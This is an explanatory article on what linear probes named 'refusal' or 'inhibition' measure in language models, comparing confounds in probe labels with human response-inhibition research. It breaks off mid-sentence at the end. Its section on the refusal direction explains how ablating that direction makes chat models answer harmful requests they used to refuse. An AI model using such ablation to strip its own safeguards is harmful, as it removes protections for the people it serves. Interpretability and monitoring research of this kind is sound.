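# What a probe named "refusal" or "inhibition" measures in a language model

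## How a probe is trained and how it gets its name

A probe is a small function that turns the internal state of a language model into a score for a named concept. Researchers use probes to find out whether a model holds certain information, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement. Some also propose using probes as monitors to flag a refusal or a deception before the model has written it. Whoever chooses the training examples also chooses the score's label, such as "refusal", "truth" or "inhibition", and that label can be wrong even if the probe classifies every training example correctly.

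### From a request to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes this vector as a running sum of the token's input embedding and the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block up to that layer. Attention blocks carry information forward from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request. A probe reads the activation at one token and one layer, which together are called its read position.

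In a chat model, the last token is often a special marker. Software formats the conversation with a chat template, a fixed layout in which markers open and close each turn, and many researchers read the activation vector at the marker that opens the model's turn. At that point the model has processed the entire request but written nothing, so it is a convenient place to detect a refusal early. The vector there can also mix information about the request with information about the reply the model is preparing.

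Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred requests that a model refuses and a few hundred that it answers, and records the activation h for each at the same read position. The probe is a vector w and a constant b, and its score is

s = w·h + b

where w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The researcher wants s to be high for refused requests and low for answered ones.

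The quickest way to compute w is to subtract the average activation of the answered requests from that of the refused ones. This difference in means ignores how widely the activations scatter within each set. Logistic regression adjusts w and b to bring 1/(1 + e^−s) as close as possible to the labels, 1 for refused and 0 for answered, so it can give less weight to directions along which refused requests vary widely. If both sets follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal logistic probe points along Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the refused and answered requests. Sadeghi and Becker point out that a trained logistic probe can deviate from this direction when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

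Researchers usually evaluate the probe by computing its AUROC on examples held out from training. AUROC is the probability that a random refused request scores higher than a random answered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking of the scores.

The same vector can also be used to change the model's behavior. Steering adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes. Ablation removes the component along w, replacing h by h − (w·h)w when w has length 1. If adding w makes a model refuse requests for recipes, and ablating w makes it answer requests it used to refuse, the direction has some causal effect on refusal. A direction that works well for probing may not work well for steering. Sadeghi and Becker built a family of vectors running from a covariance-adjusted probe to the plain difference in means, and tested it on truthfulness and sentiment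 in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best vector for steering was either the same as the best vector for probing or closer to the difference in means.

### Where the name comes from

Training takes two sets of vectors and returns a single vector. The procedure doesn't use the word "refusal", so it would return the same vector if the researcher had called the sets "cautious" and "helpful".

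Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) automated this process in *Retrieval is Enough*. They gave a language-model agent tools for handling activations and a procedure for detecting any concept a user names. Given "gender", the agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that should differ only in gender, such as "The doctor said she would call back" and the same sentence with "he". It fetches the activation at the marked word in each sentence, subtracts the average for one group from the average for the other, and stores the result as "gender_direction". The agent uses the name to write the sentences and label the result, but not to calculate the direction. If every "she" sentence also happened to be more polite, the direction could also reflect politeness, but its name would be the same.

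As a precaution, the agent must vary the sentence structure so that the direction does not track one grammatical frame. The directions work, with a mean AUROC of 0.892 over ten concepts from a public benchmark, and 0.856 when the only negatives were texts on a related topic that avoided the concept itself. The second figure is evidence that the directions detect more than the topic, though it comes from only two to eight such texts per concept. It does not show whether they also respond to politeness, or to anything else that neither the agent nor the benchmark's builders thought to vary.

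*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) compares directions built with different wrappers, the framing text around a task. Directions from the same pair of wrappers but separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions from different pairs of wrappers had a cosine of 0.37. A probe rebuilt with different wrappers is therefore, for most purposes, a different probe, even if it keeps the same name.

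Even carefully built pairs can fail to isolate the concept a probe is named for. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) used about 250 pairs per concept, kept a pair only when several independent models agreed on its label, and designed the pairs to isolate the named concept rather than a surface feature that goes with it. For three concepts, the pairs still proved low in fidelity, and the paper interprets its measurements there as describing the contrast between the two sets of sentences, not the presence of the concept. Such frankness about a label is unusual. The common practice is closer to that of *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), which treats a larger projection along the direction as meaning that the input exhibits more of the concept.

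### What else a "refusal" score could track

Refused requests differ from answered ones in many ways. Most are about something dangerous, and many involve a conflict between what the user wants and what the model's developers want. Refusals also begin with different words than answers do, and the refused prompts may be longer or odder. The score of a probe labelled "refusal", or "inhibition" if its author is thinking of the human ability to stop an action, could reflect any of these differences. The table lists six interpretations of the score, each with an input that should score high if that interpretation is right.

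| Reading | What the score would track | Input that should score high |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content | The request concerns something harmful | A question about poisons that the model answers in full, for a parent checking a garden |
| Detecting conflict | Two instructions or two possible replies compete | A system prompt that demands French and a user who asks for English |
| Deciding | The model is going to refuse, for whatever reason | A harmless question on a topic that the operator has banned |
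| Preparing the wording | The reply will open in a particular way | A request for a letter of apology that begins "I'm sorry" |
| Withholding a response | The model stops an answer it would otherwise have given | An easy question with an instruction not to reveal the answer |
| General task demand | The prompt is hard, long or unusual | A difficult sum with nothing to refuse |

Inhibition, in the strict sense, means stopping or overriding a response that would otherwise have come, and only withholding fits that definition. It is hard to tell from a refusal alone whether a model withheld anything. A model that has learned to turn down bomb-making questions may produce the refusal directly, with no other answer under way to stop. Conflict is a separate matter, because two instructions can compete regardless of which one the model follows.

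Several of these readings can hold at once, and a score can mix them. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) observes that a contrast between two items rarely lies along a single axis. It therefore names the concepts that the pair might span, builds a separate contrast for each, and injects each one alone to see how it changes the model's prediction. This method depends on someone thinking of the right concepts to name.

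### Two perfect scores

It is tempting to suppose that a very accurate probe must have found the right attribute. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, refutes this with a case that fits in two lines. Let T be 1 for a refused request and 0 for an answered one, and let N be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. (Klein states the case for any target and any second attribute.) Compare the scores

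s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

Under s₂, every refused request scores at least 1 and every answered request scores at most α, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank all refused requests above all answered ones, so both have an AUROC of 1. But s₂ also rises when a request is changed from harmless to harmful, even if the model still answers it. More test data of any kind would not distinguish the two scores, because both AUROCs are 1 for every mixture of the four cases.

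A difference in means routinely produces scores like s₂. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) state in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the method recovers the direction along which activations change with a concept if that direction is fixed and other factors are controlled. Requests gathered from ordinary use seldom meet the second condition, and the resulting error can be derived with simple algebra.

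Assume that activations are additive. Refusing adds a vector t, harmfulness adds a vector n, and everything else is noise that averages out:

h = h₀ + T·t + N·n + noise.

Let ρ be the probability that harmfulness matches the label, and let it be the same in both sets. A share ρ of refused requests is harmful, and a share ρ of answered requests is harmless. The average refused activation is then h₀ + t + ρn, the average answered activation is h₀ + (1 − ρ)n, and their difference is

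w = t + (2ρ − 1)n.

If someone now turns a harmless request into a harmful one and the model's decision stays as it was, the activation moves by n and the score moves by

w·n = t·n + (2ρ − 1)|n|².

With t and n at right angles and each of length 1, the numbers come out as follows.

| ρ | w | Score change when only harmfulness flips | Score change when only refusal flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | t | 0 | 1 |
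| 0.9 | t + 0.8n | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | t + n | 1 | 1 |

The middle row is s₂ with α = 0.8. A refused harmful request scores 1.8, a refused harmless one 1.0, an answered harmful one 0.8 and an answered harmless one 0. Without noise the AUROC is 1, so a reader can't tell from it that harmfulness has four fifths of the weight of refusal. In the bottom row the two labels agree on every training example, which is called aliasing. Training on the labels "harmful" and "harmless" instead would produce the same vector, so the data give no reason to prefer either name. The AUROC would again be 1 on test data with the same perfect match. It would fall to 0.875 on a crossed design, where all four combinations are equally common, and to 0.5 on the two rare combinations alone (refused but harmless, answered but harmful).

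In general, the coefficient of n is the share of refused requests that are harmful minus the share of answered requests that are harmful. If 95% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones are harmful, the coefficient is 0.85. Each further confound adds its own term to w. If the refused and answered examples also differ in prompt length and in how the reply opens, w includes a component for each of those differences.

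Balancing the data sets the coefficient to zero, which makes the probe's vector exactly t, the model's own vector for refusing. The term t·n remains, where n is the model's vector for harmfulness. If the cosine between t and n is 0.6, the score of a probe trained on balanced data (ρ = 0.5) still changes by 0.6 when only harmfulness flips, so the score does not measure refusal alone.

Logistic regression does better in this toy example, though not always by much. It gives less weight to directions that vary within a set, and at ρ = 0.9 harmfulness varies a little within each set. With noise of variance σ² in every direction, the covariance-adjusted vector gives n a relative weight of 0.8σ²/(σ² + 0.09) instead of 0.8. This weight is near zero when the noise is slight and 0.73 when σ² = 1. At ρ = 1 harmfulness doesn't vary within either set, so the correction can't reduce the weight on n. Klein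 ran a similar simulation in 256 dimensions with uneven noise. The shift from flipping only the second attribute rose from about 0 at ρ = 0.5 to about 0.75 of the gap between the target classes at ρ = 0.9, for both logistic probes and differences in means. Klein also found large and varied shifts on real reviews and biographies.

This illustration rests on assumptions, including that activations are additive. Real activations need not be, since a harmful request that the model refuses may produce an effect that neither harm nor refusal produces alone. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) allows for such interactions in a closely related model, which it fits to probes for whether a response is correct. The confound is the language model's own judgement of the response. When the language model correctly judges both the correct and the incorrect answer to a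 question, the difference between their activations contains the effects of correctness and judgement in equal measure. When it judges both answers alike, the effect of judgement cancels, but an interaction term between judgement and correctness remains.

Steering a model by adding w = t + 0.8n to its activations pushes it towards refusing and also towards whatever state a harmful request produces. If the model then refuses to explain how to boil an egg, t may have acted on the decision directly, or n may have made the request look harmful to the model.

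### Information a probe can decode and information the model uses

A probe might learn a task itself instead of reading the answer off the model's activations. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned a random part of speech to every word type in a corpus. They trained one probe on the real labels and another on the random ones, and called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy on the real labels by memorising them.

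Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to particular confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC in the two models.

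A model may also hold information without using it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications, which may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, summarise a test for this that Elazar and colleagues devised in 2021. The test uses a linear probe to find a feature's direction, removes that direction from the activations, and measures how much the model's performance changes.

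Comparing a probe with random labellings and removing its direction from the model were not designed to determine which of two names fits that direction. A "refusal" probe that detects harmfulness would far outperform any random labelling, because harmfulness is a real property of requests. Removing t + 0.8n takes away part of the effects of both t and n, so if the model then stops refusing, either loss could be the reason.

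## Response inhibition in the human brain: stopping, noticing or preparing

Neuroscientists have argued for more than twenty years over a similar label, "inhibition", for the function of the right inferior frontal gyrus, a fold on the lower side of the right frontal lobe. Many researchers use the label because the region becomes more active when people stop an action, and people with damage there are worse at stopping. Others think that the region responds to any important cue, and that stopping is only one possible response to such a cue. Both camps have tried to settle the question with experiments that hold one candidate process fixed while varying another.

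### Two tasks for measuring stopping

In a go/no-go task, the participant presses a button when a "go" stimulus appears, such as a plus sign, and does nothing when a "no-go" stimulus appears, such as an x. Go stimuli are usually more frequent, so pressing becomes a habit and holding back takes effort. A press on a no-go trial counts as a failure. Swick, Ashley and Turken (2008), in *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition*, used 50% no-go trials for an easy version of the task and 10% for a hard one.

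The stop-signal task asks people to cancel a response they have already begun to prepare. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, recommend a version in which an arrow appears and the participant presses the matching left or right key. On a quarter of the trials, a stop signal follows the arrow after a short delay, and the participant tries not to press. The computer lengthens the delay after each successful stop, often by 50 milliseconds, and shortens it after each failure, so the delay settles where the participant fails to stop about half the time.

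A successful stop produces no response that can be timed, so researchers infer its speed from a race model. The arrow starts a go process, and the stop signal starts an independent stop process. If the go process finishes first, the participant presses the key. Suppose someone presses on 48% of stop trials. The stop process then finishes, on average, at about the time by which 48% of ordinary go responses would have occurred. With 200 go trials, that is the time of the 96th fastest response. If that response took 540 milliseconds and the stop signal came an average of 300 milliseconds after the arrow, the stop-signal reaction time is the difference, 240 milliseconds.

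The estimated stop-signal reaction time covers everything between the signal and the cancelled press, including the time it takes to notice the signal. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore advise using a conspicuous stop signal. They also warn about trigger failures, trials on which the stop process never starts. Someone who sometimes misses the signal will have a longer estimated time, even if they stop as quickly as anyone else when they notice it.

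The region's reputation for inhibition dates to a 2003 study of brain damage by Adam Aron and colleagues. *Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation* (Choo, Matzke and colleagues, 2022) recounts that patients with damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus had longer stop-signal reaction times. Brain scans of healthy people showed that the same region was more active during stopping than during routine responses. Other frontal areas were active too, but according to *Interactive Effects of Three Core Goal Pursuit Processes on Brain Control Systems*, Aron and colleagues argued that only this one was necessary for inhibition. The theory grew to describe a circuit, which *Hierarchical Organization of Bilateral Prefrontal‐Basal Ganglia Circuits for Response Inhibition Control* calls the most influential framework in the field. In this circuit, the right inferior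 frontal gyrus and the pre-supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain, generate a stop command. The command travels through deeper structures, including the subthalamic nucleus, and suppresses activity in the motor cortex.

### What the usual comparisons leave in

To find activity related to inhibition, researchers usually subtract one kind of trial from another, much as a difference in means subtracts answered requests from refused ones. *Right inferior frontal gyrus implements motor inhibitory control via beta-band oscillations* (Schaum, Pinzuti and colleagues, 2021) discusses the two usual subtractions for the stop-signal task. One subtracts go trials from successful stop trials, which removes the response to the arrow. The result still contains the effect of an extra signal that is rare and catches the eye. The timing also differs, because the stop signal comes a few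 hundred milliseconds after the arrow.

Subtracting failed stops from successful ones avoids both problems, since the stop signal appears in both sets. But a failed stop includes a key press and the realisation that it was a mistake. If the race model is right, the go process also tends to be slower on successful stops than on failed ones. The stop process may run on failed trials too but finish late, in which case the subtraction removes some of the inhibition researchers are looking for.

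Go/no-go comparisons have their own confounds. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Segregating Top-Down Selective Attention from Response Inhibition*, list attentional detection of the no-go stimulus, monitoring of the conflict between pressing and not pressing, working memory for what each stimulus means, and error detection. Making no-go stimuli as common as go stimuli removes the effect of rarity, but it also weakens the habit of pressing, leaving less to inhibit.

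### One signal under several instructions

A rare signal could activate the region just by being surprising. Boehler, Appelbaum and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Stimulus Salience and Attentional Capture Across the Neural Hierarchy* (2011) by showing 15 people the same stimuli under two instructions. A green traffic-light symbol was the cue to press a key, and on 20% of trials a red symbol replaced it. In some blocks, red meant stop. In the others, participants were told to ignore it and press anyway, which they did about as fast as on trials without a red symbol (439 versus 436 milliseconds).

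The researchers recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen over several seconds. Parts of the parietal lobe responded to the red symbol whether or not it mattered, but the right inferior frontal gyrus responded only when the symbol meant stop, so surprise alone does not explain that region's activity. But a symbol that means stop also calls for closer attention, and Boehler and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate attention from stopping.

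Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues (2010), in *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus*, had addressed that problem a year earlier by requiring participants to attend to the signal in every block and varying what they did when it appeared. Fourteen people in an fMRI scanner saw a stream of left and right arrows, 262 in each nine-minute block. An up arrow appeared after 68 of them. In the first block, participants silently counted the up arrows without pressing any keys. In the second, they responded to each up arrow by pressing the key for the arrow before it. In the third, they pressed a key for every left or right arrow but tried to withhold the press if an up arrow followed. The stopping block always came last so that participants would not already associate the up arrow with stopping during the other two.

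The region responded to up arrows in all three blocks. If it were specialised for inhibition, it should have responded to them only in the third. Activity was higher for responding and for stopping than for counting, with no significant difference between responding and stopping. Yet stopping was much harder, with participants making an average of 13.9 errors in that block, against 0.9 when responding and 1.9 when counting. The left and right inferior frontal gyri behaved alike, which is also evidence against an inhibition centre on the right side only. Hampshire and colleagues conclude that the region belongs to a network that responds to cues relevant to the current task, and that it contributes to stopping as part of that network.

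If the region contained one group of neurons for detecting cues and another for stopping, the stopping block should have produced the most activity, because it engages both groups. To explain the equal activity in the responding block, the inhibition account would also need a third group that generates presses and happens to add as much activity as the stopping neurons do. Hampshire and colleagues find this implausible, though they do not rule out that some neurons in the region inhibit activity elsewhere. With only 14 people in their sample, the lack of a significant difference between responding and stopping is weak evidence that the two produce equal activity.

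### A signal to carry on

Schaum and colleagues argue for the inhibition account with a different control. Each trial began with a white arrow that called for a left or right press. On half the trials nothing else happened. On a quarter the arrow changed to a colour that meant stop, and on another quarter it changed to a colour that meant carry on and press. The colours were blue and green, and which one meant stop varied between participants. Stop and continue signals were therefore equally rare and equally conspicuous, and they came after similar delays, averaging just under 300 milliseconds. The continue signal slowed people's presses from 550 to 588 milliseconds.

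The main experiment recorded 59 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity at millisecond resolution. Schaum and colleagues found that the right inferior frontal gyrus and several other areas had more power in the beta band, here 12 to 32 cycles per second, during successful stops than during continue trials. The difference began in the right inferior frontal gyrus about 137 milliseconds after the signal and in the pre-supplementary motor area after 159 milliseconds, both well before the typical stop-signal reaction time of 244 milliseconds. fMRI data from 76 people, 31 of whom were also in the MEG experiment, showed higher activity for stopping in both regions too.

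As a second check on the timing, the team trained a classifier on the MEG signal from each region to tell stop trials from continue trials. It performed better than chance from 129 milliseconds in the right inferior frontal gyrus and from 163 milliseconds in the pre-supplementary motor area. Past activity in the first region also helped to predict activity in the second, more so on stop trials than on continue trials. Prediction in the opposite direction showed no such difference. People whose first region influenced the second more than the reverse tended to stop faster (a correlation of −0.33). Schaum and colleagues conclude from this evidence that the right inferior frontal gyrus starts the process of stopping and that its role is not mainly attentional.

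The continue signal rules out rarity, conspicuousness and delay as explanations for the difference, but not everything else that separates stopping from pressing. Beta power falls while a person prepares a movement, and on continue trials the person goes on to press. To limit this problem, Schaum and colleagues discarded continue trials with a press sooner than 244 milliseconds after the signal. Half of the remaining presses came within 359 milliseconds, and the analysis window ran to 350, so the later part of the difference may partly reflect movement. The earliest part is harder to explain this way, although preparation starts before the press. Schaum and colleagues leave open whether the beta change stops the action or results from a pause in starting it. They also say the region may belong to a more general control network.

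The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. After a continue signal, participants should do what they were about to do anyway, while Hampshire's up arrow was a cue to press in one block and to withhold a press in another. The table compares the conditions in which a rare signal appeared.

| Rare signal | Does it matter to the task? | Does it change what the hand does? | Does it require stopping? | Right inferior frontal activity |
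|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored stop signal (Boehler) | No | No | No | No clear response |
| Signal to count (Hampshire) | Yes | No | No | Present, but lower than for stopping |
| Signal to continue (Schaum) | Yes | No | No | Lower than for stopping |
| Signal to press (Hampshire) | Yes | Yes | No | Not significantly different from stopping |
| Signal to stop (all three) | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |

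Activity follows the third column more closely than the fourth. The region may respond most strongly when a cue calls for a change of action, such as stopping. Boehler and colleagues cite a go/no-go experiment that fits this reading, in which a rare stimulus calling for an extra button press activated the region more strongly than no-go stimuli did.

This reading also has weaknesses, because it compares studies that used different methods and measured somewhat different places. Hampshire and colleagues averaged activity over an area that extended into the neighbouring insula. Judging by the published coordinates, the MEG peak in Schaum and colleagues' study was about 27 millimetres from the centre of that area. However, Hampshire and colleagues also searched the rest of the right inferior frontal gyrus for extra activity during stopping, and found none even at a lenient threshold.

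Hampshire's stopping block may also have demanded less inhibition than it appears to. Participants withheld the press on about 80% of the up arrows, even though the up arrow came 300 to 900 milliseconds after the arrow before it. In Schaum's experiment, an average delay of about 295 milliseconds made people fail to stop half the time. Hampshire's participants may therefore have waited to see whether an up arrow was coming. Verbruggen and colleagues warn that waiting changes the nature of the stopping process, so they recommend adjusting the delay to each person's performance. Hampshire and colleagues could not do this because the counting and responding blocks had no failed stops on which to base the delay.

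### What damage to the region impairs

Studies of brain damage can show whether stopping depends on a region, much as ablation shows whether a language model's behavior depends on a direction. Choo and colleagues repeated the 2003 study with a model of the race that also estimates trigger failures. They tested 16 patients with damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus, 16 with damage elsewhere, and 32 healthy people matched to the patients by age and sex.

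The stop process failed to start on an estimated 16% of stop trials in the first group of patients, compared with 3% in their healthy counterparts and 2% in the patients with damage elsewhere. The standard method gave stop-signal reaction times of 307 milliseconds for the first group and 231 for their counterparts. Accounting for these trigger failures in the model changed the estimates to 268 and 232, which cut the gap by about half. Choo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to slower encoding of the stop signal, based on which part of the distribution of stopping times had shifted.

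They also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. In healthy people, short bursts of beta activity over the front of the head were more common on successful stops than on go trials. The patients with right inferior frontal damage did not show this increase. When a frontal burst did occur in these patients, the usual bursts over the sensorimotor areas followed. The patients could apparently carry out a stop once it had begun, but they often failed to begin one.

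Schaum and colleagues also place the region at the start of the stopping process. The disagreement is over whether it is involved in noticing the signal or in issuing a command to stop. Damage to either function would cause trigger failures. The original lesion result was therefore sound evidence that the region matters for stopping, but it did not show that the region itself does the inhibiting. The left side matters as well as the right. Swick and colleagues tested 12 patients with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus and the insula, and concluded that the left region is critical for response inhibition.

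### Preparation and attention before the stop

Hong and colleagues separated some of these processes in time. They recorded 30 people with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage on the scalp. Each trial began with an arrow pointing left or right. Participants directed their attention to that side without moving their eyes and got ready to press. At least a second later, a plus sign or an x appeared on one side. On the attended side, they pressed for the plus sign and withheld the press for the x. They ignored any symbol on the other side and did not press.

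Four features of the EEG served as markers:

| Marker | When it appeared | What Hong and colleagues take it to reflect | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNV, a slow negative voltage | 800 to 1,200 ms after the arrow | Preparing to respond | Before all targets |
| N1 | 170 to 210 ms after the target | Attention | Larger for targets on the attended side |
| N2 | About 320 ms after the target | Conflict between responses | Only for an x on the attended side |
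| P3 at the front and centre of the head | About 355 or 460 ms after the target | Inhibition | For an x on the attended side, and for all ignored targets |

The cue makes preparation measurable before the participant knows whether to press. When a target is ignored, the participant withholds a press without having to tell a plus sign from an x. Ignored targets produced no N2 but did produce a P3, which came about 100 milliseconds earlier than for an attended x. People with a stronger preparatory signal also had a larger P3 after ignored targets (the correlation was −0.61, with a minus sign because the preparatory voltage is negative). It makes sense that people who prepare more have more to cancel.

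Hong and colleagues then estimated where in the brain the P3 came from. The midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, was more active for both an attended x and ignored targets than on go trials. The inferior frontal gyrus was more active only for an attended x. The researchers therefore attribute inhibition to the midcingulate cortex and attentional control to the inferior frontal gyrus.

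The second assignment doesn't quite follow, because participants attended to the plus sign as closely as to the x, yet the x produced more inferior frontal activity. Attention alone cannot explain that difference, so the activity may depend on attending to a target and then deciding not to press. Inhibition may also have been weak, because only one trial in four called for a press and participants made errors on fewer than 1% of trials. Hong and colleagues reply that the preparatory signal was strong, which shows that people did get ready to press. Their case for the midcingulate cortex also depends on whether the P3 deserves the label "inhibition", which earlier researchers had also given to the N2.

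### Several processes called inhibition

Even a perfect control for attention would not show which kind of inhibition a region supports. Psychologists distinguish at least three kinds. Interference control keeps distracting information from affecting a response. Inhibition of a prepotent response holds back a fast, automatic response before it starts. Suppression of an ongoing response cancels one already under way. Go/no-go tasks mainly test the second kind, and stop-signal tasks mainly test the third.

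Afonso Junior, Machado‐Pinheiro and Carreiro (2025), in *Frontal and Parietal Activities Associated With Different Inhibitory Processes*, tested all three in a single task. The 52 participants saw a colour word between two coloured bars and chose the bar that matched the word's meaning. In the easiest condition, the word "blue", for example, was printed in blue. In the second, it was printed in red and the wrong bar was green, so the ink was a distraction. In the third, the wrong bar was also red, which tempted people to choose it because it matched the ink. Average response times rose from 554 to 651 to 682 milliseconds. Later blocks added a stop signal on a third of the trials.

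The researchers measured blood oxygen near the brain's surface by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. The distracting ink raised activity in the left inferior frontal cortex and in parts of both parietal lobes. The tempting wrong bar raised activity farther forward in the left inferior frontal cortex. Adding stop signals to the easiest condition raised activity in the right inferior frontal cortex. Afonso Junior and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of inhibition use partly different regions.

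The third result agrees with the traditional view of the right side, but the blocks with stop signals also contained a rare event to notice, and the experiment had no continue signal as a control. The analysis combined successful and failed stops, and more than half failed. Adding stop signals to the second condition, where the ink was a distraction, lowered activity in the right inferior frontal cortex, although the instruction to stop was the same. The authors suggest that cancelling a response also shuts down the control processes that the colour task had engaged. If so, the region's activity depends on what else the person is doing, and a rise or fall in it is not a simple measure of stopping. The method's resolution is also only about 3 centimetres.

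Other evidence points to more overlap between the kinds of inhibition. A meta-analysis, *Distinct neural activation patterns of age in subcomponents of inhibitory control*, found that cognitive inhibition and response inhibition both activate the inferior frontal gyrus, the insula and the middle cingulate cortex. This overlap does not show that inhibition is a single ability, because two tasks can activate the same region through different processes.

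### Two differences from a language model

Researchers can measure a language model much more directly than neuroscientists can measure a brain. fMRI records blood oxygen in blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, and studies of brain damage depend on the injuries patients happen to have. In a model with open weights, a researcher can record every activation exactly, run the same prompt again with one direction removed, and then restore it. Hampshire and colleagues could only argue that separate groups of neurons for cues and for stopping were unlikely, whereas a researcher studying a model can look for separate directions and alter each one in turn, although this better access does not remove the confounds in a contrast.

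The other difference is that in the stop-signal task, a movement is already under way when the signal arrives, and the delay between the two determines whether the person stops in time. A language model normally receives the whole prompt, including any instruction not to answer, before it writes its first token. It has no response under way for a later signal to interrupt, so nothing corresponds to a stop-signal reaction time. A go/no-go style test transfers more easily, because the cue and the decision to respond or withhold can both fall within one prompt. But since no response has visibly started, a researcher still needs other evidence that the model was preparing the answer it withheld.

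## Refusal probes and the harmfulness of the request

The best-known direction with a one-word label is the "refusal direction". In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed one for each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models refuse far less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. But Arditi and colleagues built it by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so "harmfulness direction" would have been an equally natural name.

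### The 2024 refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a virus that destroys data, from public test sets, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They ran each model on both sets and recorded its activations at every layer, at each template token after the instruction. For each combination of layer and token, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones to get a candidate direction. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidates.

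The team then used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose among the candidates. They picked the one whose ablation most lowered the odds that the model would open its reply like a refusal. The candidate also had to make refusal likely on harmless prompts when added, and leave the model's other predictions nearly unchanged when ablated. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only control whether the model writes a word such as "I", which begins many refusals.

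The label therefore depends on both the harmfulness of the requests, which produced the candidates, and the model's refusals, which determined the choice among them. In nine of the 13 models, the selected candidate came from the last template token. In three others, including both Llama 3 models, it came from the marker that closes the user's turn, immediately after the instruction.

Arditi and colleagues tested the selected directions on new prompts. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablating the directions sharply reduced those refusals. Adding them made the models refuse ordinary Alpaca requests. The directions clearly have a causal effect on refusal, but these tests cannot show whether they act on the decision itself or on the model's estimate of how dangerous the request is.

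One published example fits the reading that the direction represents danger. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The model may have given that reason only because refusals usually include one, so the example is only suggestive. Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional name and accept that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger".

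### One contrast, two names

Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all everyday ones, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" agree on almost every prompt in a contrast like this. Arditi and colleagues made the agreement even closer in their validation and test sets. They dropped harmful instructions that the model would probably answer and harmless ones that it would probably refuse, judging by the first token of its reply. This filtering suited their test of whether an intervention could reverse the model's usual behavior, but it also removed the prompts that could have shown whether the direction follows harmfulness or refusal.

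Researchers have used both "refusal" and "harmfulness" to name directions built this way, which is the aliasing described earlier. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) subtracts the average activation for 450 Alpaca prompts from the average for 450 prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and calls the result the refusal direction. In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace subtract the Alpaca average from the average for another harmful set and call the result a harmfulness direction. Neither calculation uses the model's replies.

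A probe trained on whether the model refused can still pick up whether the request was harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares requests that a model refuses with requests that it answers, as a refusal direction should. This comparison separates refusal from harmfulness only if it includes enough harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers.

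### Four groups of requests

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmless requests that were refused and harmful requests that were answered for three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B). The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions that contain alarming words. One asks how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. Answered harmful requests were harder to find because the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, a similar set. Zhao and colleagues therefore added Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, including some that models often answer.

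Zhao and colleagues read the activations at two positions: the last token of the instruction, such as its final word or question mark, and the last token of the template, just before the reply. Leaving out the template tokens after the instruction lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. They suspected that much of the refusal forms only at those tokens. The rates could also have dropped because a model may continue the text instead of replying to it when nothing marks the end of the user's turn.

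At each layer and position, the researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful requests (μ_RH) and those of answered harmless requests (μ_AH). They then scored the activation h of any other request by comparing it with the two averages:

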